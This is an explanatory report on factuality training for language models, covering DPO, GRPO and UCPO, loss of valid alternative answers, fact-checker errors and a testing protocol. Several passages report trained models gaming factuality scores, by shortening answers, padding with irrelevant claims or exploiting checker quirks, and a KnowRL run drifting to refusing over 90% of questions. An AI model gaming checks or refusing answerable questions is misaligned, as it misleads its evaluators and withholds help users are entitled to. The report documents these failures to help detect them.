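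Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, matters more than any of these differences. A temperature of T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.1 turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 58 to 1. For one-word answers, a low temperature therefore has the same effect during use as a low β has in training. On the first set of prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 cut content variety from 0.258 to 0.069 for the SFT model and from 0.246 to 0.069 for the DPO model.

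### Different words for the same answer

"Italy", "It's Italy" and "One neighbour is Italy" give the same answer in different words. The replies "Italy", "Austria" and "France" are more useful to someone who wants alternatives, even if their wording is otherwise identical.

Training can make a model vary its wording without varying its answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this deliberately, as part of a method for detecting hallucinations. Each of its DPO pairs has a preferred set that gives the same answer in varied words and a rejected set that is repetitive. A model trained this way could score well on wording variety while giving the same answer, such as Italy, every time.

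Factuality tuning made Tian and colleagues' models write in a plainer style, which would lower wording variety even if every fact survived. Measuring lost answers requires a list of correct answers and a count of how many the model still gives.

### Why one answer can win when rewards are equal

In theory, equal rewards preserve both Italy and Austria as answers. Online training can still drift towards one of them because it estimates its updates from a few sampled answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how this happens with GRPO.

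Suppose the model names Italy and Austria with a probability of 0.45 each and Spain with a probability of 0.10. GRPO samples eight answers, and by chance five are Italy and two are Austria. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.875. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, gives:

| Answer | Before | Samples | Advantage of each | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
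| Italy | 0.45 | 5 | +0.125 | 0.58 |
| Austria | 0.45 | 2 | +0.125 | 0.40 |
| Spain | 0.10 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.03 |

The step made the model more accurate, but Austria became less likely even though the checker had marked it correct both times it appeared. The step reinforced each sample of Italy as strongly as each sample of Austria, but there were more samples of Italy.

The next group of eight will probably contain more Italys again. Lochab and colleagues show that the logarithm of the odds between two correct answers changes on average in proportion to

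K · A · ( π(Italy) − π(Austria) )

where K is the number of samples and A the advantage of a correct answer. When the two are exactly equal, the average change is zero, but chance soon makes them unequal, and the larger one then tends to keep growing. A rare answer is in a worse position. If the model names Liechtenstein 1% of the time, the name appears in only 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups it gets no reward, and it loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain.

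*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares these random changes to genetic drift, in which a gene can become more common by luck alone. The typical size of the changes shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so sampling four times as many answers halves it. Larger groups do not weaken the leading answer's tendency to stay ahead, however.

The drift also continues only while the model makes errors, because a group of eight correct answers has no effect on training. If the model already answers a question correctly every time, its mix of correct answers stays the same unless training on other questions changes it.

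Lochab and colleagues checked their account in a small simulation with three correct outputs among several wrong ones. GRPO moved nearly all the probability to the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs began equally likely, one correct output still came to dominate, and which one depended on chance. The simulation omitted the KL penalty, which would have favoured the original ratio between the correct outputs, but Lochab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gai and colleagues (2025) that finds a similar imbalance with the penalty in place.

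*CoRPO* (2025) summarises other experiments with similar results. GRPO tended to reinforce already likely answers and neglect rare ones. Only rewarding correct answers reduced diversity, while only penalising wrong answers improved results for both single and repeated attempts.

### A test on mathematics problems

To counteract the drift, Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO so that rarer correct answers get a larger share of the reward. They call the method uniform-correct policy optimisation, or UCPO. If q is the probability of a correct answer relative to the other correct ones sampled, and n is the number of correct samples, each one gets the weight

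w = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over the correct samples)

The setting τ controls how strongly UCPO favours rare answers, and at τ = 0 UCPO is ordinary GRPO. Suppose the model is three times as likely to answer Italy as Austria, and a group contains three Italy answers and one Austria answer. GRPO gives Austria 25% of the total weight, while UCPO at τ = 0.5 gives it 37.5%. Training is at its optimum only when all correct answers are equally likely.

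The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five sets of mathematics questions. The table shows the average share of problems solved on a single attempt and the share for which at least one of 64 attempts was correct.

| Model | GRPO: 1 attempt / 64 attempts | UCPO: 1 attempt / 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% / 74.8% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
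| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% / 79.7% | 47.6% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% / 68.4% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

With 64 attempts, UCPO scored 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO. Its correct solutions also contained more distinct equations, with an average score of 0.215 compared with 0.182 for GRPO. With a single attempt, UCPO matched GRPO on two models and scored two points lower on the third.

Competition problems usually have one correct final answer, so correct solutions differ mainly in method. A model that keeps several methods is more likely to find one that works on a hard problem, which explains the gain over many attempts. The results support the claim that GRPO narrows the set of correct outputs, but they don't show how many correct answers a model would lose on factual questions, such as those asking for a country, an author or a treatment.

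Equal probability is also a questionable goal for factual questions. Lochab and colleagues defend it as the safest choice if some correct answers later become unavailable. A model that names each of Switzerland's five neighbours equally often would still be right 80% of the time if one of them became unacceptable. But a fact-checker sometimes accepts false answers, often ones the model rarely gives, and UCPO would give these extra weight because they are rare.

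### Ties, dropped pairs and diverse pairs

Developers who use preference pairs can let labellers mark a tie instead of forcing a choice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the DPO loss to such labels. One of its two versions uses the Rao-Kupper model, which adds a threshold α to Bradley-Terry. If d is the first answer's reward minus the second's, a labeller prefers the first with probability σ(d − α), prefers the second with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise marks a tie. With α = 1, the probability of a tie is 46% for two equally good answers and 10% for two answers with a reward gap of 3.

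For a pair with a clear winner the loss is −log σ(d − α). For a tie it is, apart from a constant,

L = −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α)

which is lowest at d = 0. In DPO, d is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, so a gap of zero means that the two answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. If Austria was a tenth as likely as Italy before training, a tie label tends to keep it there. Nor does the label stop both answers from losing probability to Spain. Ties therefore work best alongside pairs that set each correct answer against a false one.

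Some pairs of answers labelled as ties will differ in accuracy, as they did in the test by Findeis and colleagues, so a checker that looks up both answers would be a better source of tie labels.

Dropping every pair in which both answers are correct is simpler, but it would remove a lot of data from some datasets, such as a third of the F-DPO dataset. The loss hardly matters for one-word answers, because a choice between Italy and Austria contains no useful information when both are correct. With longer answers, the pair may show which of two accurate explanations is clearer. Dropping it could therefore make a model less helpful, as removing pairs of two safe answers did in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Other pairs can also still change the balance between the two answers after their pair is dropped, whereas a tie label resists such changes.

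A third option is to choose preference pairs that promote rare correct answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) samples a pool of answers and sets a reward threshold. It marks the most diverse answer above the threshold as chosen and the least diverse answer below it as rejected, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the Switzerland question: Italy six times, Spain twice, and Austria and Poland once each. A fact-checker passes Italy and Austria, and the developer defines diversity as rarity within the pool. The preference pair is then Austria, the rarest correct answer, over Spain, the most common wrong one. If the developer instead picked the chosen answer at random from the seven correct ones, it would be Italy six times out of seven. No correct answer can become the rejected one, as long as the checker is right and the threshold separates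 true from false.

The threshold is harder to set for long answers, which are rarely all true or all false. If the threshold is a factual precision of 0.8, for example, the most unusual biography that passes may also be one of the less accurate. *DIVE* (2025) reports that choosing answers for diversity alone could reduce accuracy, possibly because it selected poor-quality outliers. The method therefore removes low-quality answers first and then selects for diversity among the rest. This reduces the risk of promoting unusual answers that are false, but it requires a checker that is reliable for unusual answers, which are the hardest to check.

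### When one reliable answer is enough

Someone who asks for a country that borders Switzerland needs only one. A model that always says Italy is always correct, and it gives everyone the same answer. Lochab and colleagues' results fit this view, since the method that preserved more correct solutions was no better when each model had one try.

This holds when any correct answer would serve the user equally well and the user will ask only once. It is also a good reason to prefer concentration when the alternatives are doubtful. If a model's confidence is 99% for Italy and 70% for Liechtenstein, naming both equally often would produce more errors than always naming Italy.

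One correct answer is not enough when the user's circumstances make it unsuitable, or when the user needs more than one. Two drugs may both be standard treatments for a condition, but a patient allergic to the first needs the second. A student who has already written Italy may ask for another example, and a researcher may sample many answers to collect possible explanations. A model that has nearly stopped producing the alternatives is less useful to these people, although its accuracy on single answers looks perfect.

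A model that strongly prefers Italy may still be able to name the other four countries. "List every country that borders Switzerland" is a different prompt with one complete answer, and training on the first prompt may hardly affect it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model that had learned to abstain was as accurate as before when the prompt required an answer. Asking for valid alternatives may recover them just as easily, so a test for lost answers should include a request for the full list.

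## How to test for these failures

A model's factuality score can rise after training because the model makes fewer false claims. It can also rise because the model gives less information, strays from the question, refuses more questions or writes in a style that the checker scores more highly. The following protocol helps distinguish these causes.

| Step | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Train every method from the same model, with the same prompts, labels and number of fact-checks | Crediting the algorithm with an effect of the data |
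| 2. Plant errors among the pairs to be labelled, and have experts recheck real pairs | Labels that favour confident falsehoods |
| 3. Score the answers with a second checker and a human sample | Gains that appear only with the training checker |
| 4. Count correct, false and irrelevant claims, and abstentions | Precision gained by saying little |
| 5. Penalise wrong short answers more than abstentions | Guessing |
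| 6. Sample many answers to questions with several accepted ones | Lost valid alternatives |
| 7. Test new topics at several checkpoints | Overfitting |
| 8. Work out the number of questions in advance | Mistaking chance for progress |

### Give every method the same start

Suppose a developer wants to compare DPO with GRPO using 32,000 fact-checks per training run. For DPO, the starting model writes eight answers to each of 4,000 prompts. GRPO makes one pass over the same prompts, also with eight answers each, and the same checker scores both sets. If GRPO's reward includes relevance, the score used to pick the preferred answer in each DPO pair should include it too. A third run can use DPO in two rounds of 2,000 prompts each, with fresh answers from the updated model in the second round. This helps show how much of any difference comes from the fresh answers and how much from the loss function.

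The same β can have different effects in DPO and GRPO, so the developer should tune it separately for each method, using the same number of runs, for example one at each of five values. The developer should then choose each method's β using questions that don't appear in the final test.

Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the scores from repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from the seeds alone. Averaging five runs of each method reduces that to 1.3 points, while adding test questions doesn't reduce it.

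Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt so far at a common test in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including FLAME's DPO recipe and the Meta team's GRPO recipe, and scored all the results the same way. No method clearly beat the original model, apart from a small gain for GRPO on one measure and an apparent gain that was an artefact of very short answers. The training step after SFT changed precision by less than three points.

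This is good evidence that the published gains are hard to reproduce on a small budget. It's weaker evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning, because each method kept its own training data and reward. The researchers trained each method only once, and they ran GRPO for about a tenth of the published number of steps. They also trained their version of FLAME on answers from Llama-2-70B instead of the model's own, which the original FLAME experiments give good reason to avoid.

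### Plant errors among the pairs

To audit labels, a developer can take answers that a careful checker has verified, change a fact or two in a copy of each, and mix the resulting pairs into the labellers' normal work. The labellers' accuracy is the share of pairs in which they choose the unaltered answer, as in the test by Findeis and colleagues.

An overall accuracy doesn't separate noise from bias, so the audit should also vary the tone. Here is an invented result with 200 pairs in each row:

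| Tone of the two answers | Labellers choose the true answer |
|---|---|
| Both neutral | 85% |
| True answer confident, false one hesitant | 95% |
| True answer hesitant, false one confident | 45% |

The last row suggests that training on these labels could favour confident falsehoods, although the 75% average looks like ordinary carelessness. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for that row is about 7 points either way, so a developer would need more pairs to be sure. The batch should also include pairs of two true answers, such as "Italy" and "Austria" for a country bordering Switzerland. If labellers rarely mark these as ties, a model trained on the data will learn to drop valid alternatives.

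Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so experts should recheck a random sample of real pairs without seeing the first labels. The sample has to include pairs the first labellers agreed on, since they may all have missed the same error.

At the earlier figure of $520 for a pair of 20-claim medical answers, having experts recheck 300 pairs would cost $156,000. If an automatic checker supplied the labels, experts can instead recheck 300 randomly chosen claims for about $3,900. This estimates the checker's error rate on claims, but not the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

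### How reliable are FActScore and VeriScore?

Min and colleagues tested versions of FActScore against human labels for biographies of 183 people. Their error rate is the gap between the checker's overall score and the human score, not the share of claims the checker gets wrong. The table gives each judge's estimate of factual precision, in per cent, for three systems.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity (uses web search) |
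|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama with Wikipedia passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| The same, if a second model also finds the wording likely | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A checker can get the average score right while misjudging many claims, if it accepts about as many false claims as it rejects true ones. On InstructGPT's output, random verdicts came closer to the human score than Llama with Wikipedia passages did. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than Llama, but its averages were too high because it mostly erred by accepting false claims. For building preference pairs, accuracy on single claims matters more than a correct average, since the checker has to rank two answers to the same prompt.

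Which version of the checker was best also depended on which model wrote the biographies. The version that used the second model gave nearly exact scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but its score for Perplexity was ten points too low. A developer can't assume that a checker validated on one model will be equally accurate on another, or on the same model after training.

VeriScore tends to make the opposite mistake, rejecting claims that are supported. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims against the search results without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and they agreed on 78% of them. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of those VeriScore had accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it had rejected were unsupported. These figures exclude the claims they disagreed on, which were probably harder to judge.

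Such an audit makes it possible to correct a score. If VeriScore accepts a share P of the claims, a is the share of accepted claims that people confirm, and b the share of rejected claims that people confirm as unsupported, then

corrected precision = P·a + (1 − P)·(1 − b)

VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in the untrained Llama model's biographies. With a = 0.97 and b = 0.65, the corrected figure is 57%. This estimate is rough because the audit pooled claims from several models and two kinds of prompt.

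Extracting the claims is another source of error. In a comparison reported by Song and colleagues, three annotators preferred the claims from SAFE, an earlier checker that also uses web search, to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore's claims are therefore sensible, but they can change between runs. Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

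Checking claims one at a time also misses errors in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about different people called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports each claim for at least one of them, so FActScore gives the paragraph 100%, even though the paragraph as a whole describes no real person.

Newer checkers are mostly faster. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, a small model that extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact, which reduces searching by first checking its confidence in a claim. VeriFastScore's results correlate strongly with VeriScore's, but this doesn't make them accurate, since VeriScore rejects many supported claims and a close copy would too.

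To test a new checker, a developer can start with the human-labeled biographies from the FActScore work. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the list before judging each claim. The texts date from 2023, so the developer also needs labels for a current model's answers.

Accuracy alone can be misleading in such a test. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate but finds no errors. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, would be only 0.47. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) notes that the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when most claims have the same label.

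### Why one checker isn't enough

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A model whose claims are 60% true scores 52%, and one whose claims are 70% true scores 59%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 7. Now suppose the better model writes about more obscure facts, and the checker accepts only 70% of its true claims. Its score drops to 52%, the same as the other model's.

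If the same checker is used for training and testing, the model may learn to make the kinds of false claim that the checker accepts. A second checker should therefore use different evidence as well as a different language model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* changed only the judging model, and acknowledges the risk that the trained model adapted to quirks of VeriScore's method.

Changing the evidence used to check facts can change which model looks best. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. The GRPO and FLAME models scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia. Neither ranking is obviously right, because Wikipedia leaves out many true facts and a web search can return pages about someone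 else.

Having people check a sample of claims helps to settle such cases. The developer draws equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims from each model, hides the model's name and the verdict from the annotators, and uses their labels to calculate each model's corrected precision separately. The annotators should also read some answers in full to catch those that mix up different people or leave out facts in a misleading way.

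### Count claims, relevance and abstentions together

FAITH, one of the five methods Amatya and colleagues tested, was trained on questions with short answers. It had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. But the training cut the average biography from 274 words to three, and from 12.0 supported claims to 0.4.

Precision can depend heavily on how a test scores answers that contain no claims. On general factual prompts, FAITH's precision was 10% when these answers counted as zero and 78% when the researchers excluded them. A report should therefore give the number of correct claims, false claims and abstentions per prompt alongside the precision.

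VeriScore's F1 takes detail into account, but it depends on K, the number of claims a full answer should contain. Choosing K with a different group of models changed the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies from 0.33 to 0.44. For this reason, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports the raw number of supported claims.

Counting correct claims doesn't show whether they answer the question. One GRPO model had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez and wrote about garden designers in general, but it still scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of its reward. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual prompts. On the general prompts, the GRPO model's precision was slightly higher than the untrained model's before irrelevant claims were removed (62.4% against 61.8%) and slightly lower afterward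 (47.1% against 49.1%). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The filter is a language model and makes mistakes. Human annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant but only 55% of its decisions to remove one as irrelevant. The filtered scores are therefore too low, and it's best to report both filtered and unfiltered scores. People or another judging model should also compare whole answers, since an answer can be accurate and relevant but still poorly explained.

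### Scoring guesses and abstentions

Tests with short questions usually score a model by its share of right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this keeps models hallucinating, because a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth may score abstaining below an answer with errors.

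Amatya and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, clearly show the effect. The official summary score, F, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions the model attempts. The last column gives a score per 100 questions, with a point subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | F | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
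| Untrained Llama | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.057 | −12.0 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 0.066 | −48.2 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The GRPO model had higher accuracy and a higher F-score than the untrained model, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When each wrong answer lost one point, the GRPO model scored much lower than the untrained model, and both scored lower than a model that never answers.

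Accuracy on attempted questions alone can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. Amatya and colleagues tested the released version of KnowRL, a GRPO method for short questions, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusals rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, with the kind of confidence target that He and colleagues later trained a model to follow. The models weren't told about the penalties in the table above, so that column shows how their ordinary behaviour scores under those penalties, not how well they can follow a target.

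Asking the same questions at several confidence targets tests what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. As the target rises, a well-calibrated model should drop its doubtful answers first and keep the well-founded ones. They argue that adding targets to established tests would matter more than creating another hallucination test, because developers mostly compete on the established ones. Stating the target also avoids arguments about how severe a hidden penalty should be.

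The test should include one round in which the model must answer. Chen and colleagues used such a round to show that their model had become more cautious without losing knowledge. The judge should stay the same throughout, since Amatya and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with another model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA.

### Count the valid answers that remain

None of these scores can detect a lost alternative. Suppose a model names Italy, Austria and France equally often as countries that border Switzerland, and after training names Italy almost every time. The effective number of answers measures the difference. It is the exponential of the entropy:

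N = exp( −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of each accepted answer among the model's correct answers.

| | Italy | Austria | France | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% | 3.0 |
| After training | 96% | 2% | 2% | 100% | 1.2 |

The calculation has to leave out wrong answers. If a model names Italy 40% of the time, Austria 40% and Spain, the wrong answer, 20%, the effective number over all its answers is 2.9. If training removes Spain, the effective number falls to 2, which looks like a loss of variety. The effective number over the correct answers alone is 2 both before and after training.

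To estimate these shares, the developer samples many answers to each question before and after training, at the same temperature, and matches them to the list of accepted answers. An answer with a 2% probability will be missing from 50 samples more than a third of the time, and from 150 samples about 5% of the time. The developer should also check frequent answers that aren't on the list, since some will be correct answers its compilers forgot, and should use a separate prompt to ask the model for the complete list of neighbours.

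SimpleQA can't test for the loss of valid answers because its questions are meant to have only one right answer. AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020, is more suitable. It contains questions with more than one reading and lists an answer for each, such as the dates of a film's premiere and general release. But a model that says which reading it chose and answers only that one may be giving a good reply. NoveltyBench, from 2025, has prompts with many acceptable answers and counts how many different ones a model gives. Many of its prompts are creative, so they have no fixed list of correct answers.

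Developers may get a better factual test by writing their own questions from a database, such as "Name a country that borders Switzerland" or "Name a novel by Jane Austen". Each of these questions has a complete list of valid answers that a person can check.

### Test new topics at several checkpoints

A model can become more accurate about the people in its training data but no better, or worse, about everyone else. The test should therefore include new questions about the training topics, questions about new topics of the same kind, and ordinary requests. If only the first set improves, the model has probably memorised its training answers. If the first two sets improve but answers to ordinary requests get worse, training has damaged the model's general behaviour.

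All the measures should be repeated at several points in training, because a failure can appear suddenly. KnowRL gives a right answer 2 points, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1, so attempting a question pays only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues ran it with the published settings but without its first SFT stage, refusals rose as follows:

| Part of training | Refusals |
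|---|---|
| First fifth | 7.2% |
| Second fifth | 14.2% |
| Third fifth | 33.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 93.1% |
| Last fifth | 96.8% |

A developer who stopped halfway would have seen a somewhat cautious model, and one who tested only at the end would have thought the method never worked.

The questions used to choose the best checkpoint should be separate from those in the final test. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. When every checkpoint answers the same questions, the errors are less independent, so the bias is usually smaller. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes it.

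### How many questions are enough?

Suppose one model answers 30% of questions wrongly and another 25%. To detect the difference, each model needs to answer about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will find a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.30 and 0.25, n is about 1,250.

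The commonly used biography test has 183 prompts. With 183 right-or-wrong questions per model, a test would detect the same difference only about one time in five, and it would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

Giving both models the same questions can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose both are wrong on 20% of the questions, only the first is wrong on 10%, and only the second is wrong on 5%. The error rates are still 30% and 25%, but about 470 shared questions are enough. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would differ on 40% of the questions, and the test would again need about 1,250.

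Amatya and colleagues used such a paired test on TruthfulQA. After the GRPO stage, the model got 38 questions right that it had got wrong after SFT, and got 42 wrong that it had got right. The net loss of four questions out of 817 is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Biographies need a different calculation because each is scored on precision, the share of its claims that are correct, rather than as right or wrong. If precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 390 biographies per model. If both models write about the same people and their scores correlate at 0.6, about 160 people are enough. A paired test on 183 people can therefore be adequate for a 5-point difference, but only if the scores correlate that strongly, which the developer should check in a pilot.

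A test on 183 biographies with 28 claims each should be treated as having 183 samples rather than over 5,000, because claims in the same biography aren't independent. If a model confuses the subject with someone else, most of the claims will be wrong. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of an answer, and suggest that early errors lead to later ones. Obscure subjects also lower the accuracy of a whole biography, and a checker may count the same claim twice in slightly different words.

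The standard correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With m = 28 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 6.4, so the 5,124 claims are equivalent to about 800 independent ones.

A paired bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The developer draws 183 people at random from the 183, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models on that sample, keeping all the claims about each person together. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs, so the developer should also train with several seeds.

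Testing many methods on many measures raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% even if no method works. Holm's correction, which Amatya and colleagues applied, reduces this risk by setting a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. Their GRPO model's gain of 0.017 in relevance-filtered F1 on biographies remained significant after the correction, but not when they raised K from 20 to 23.
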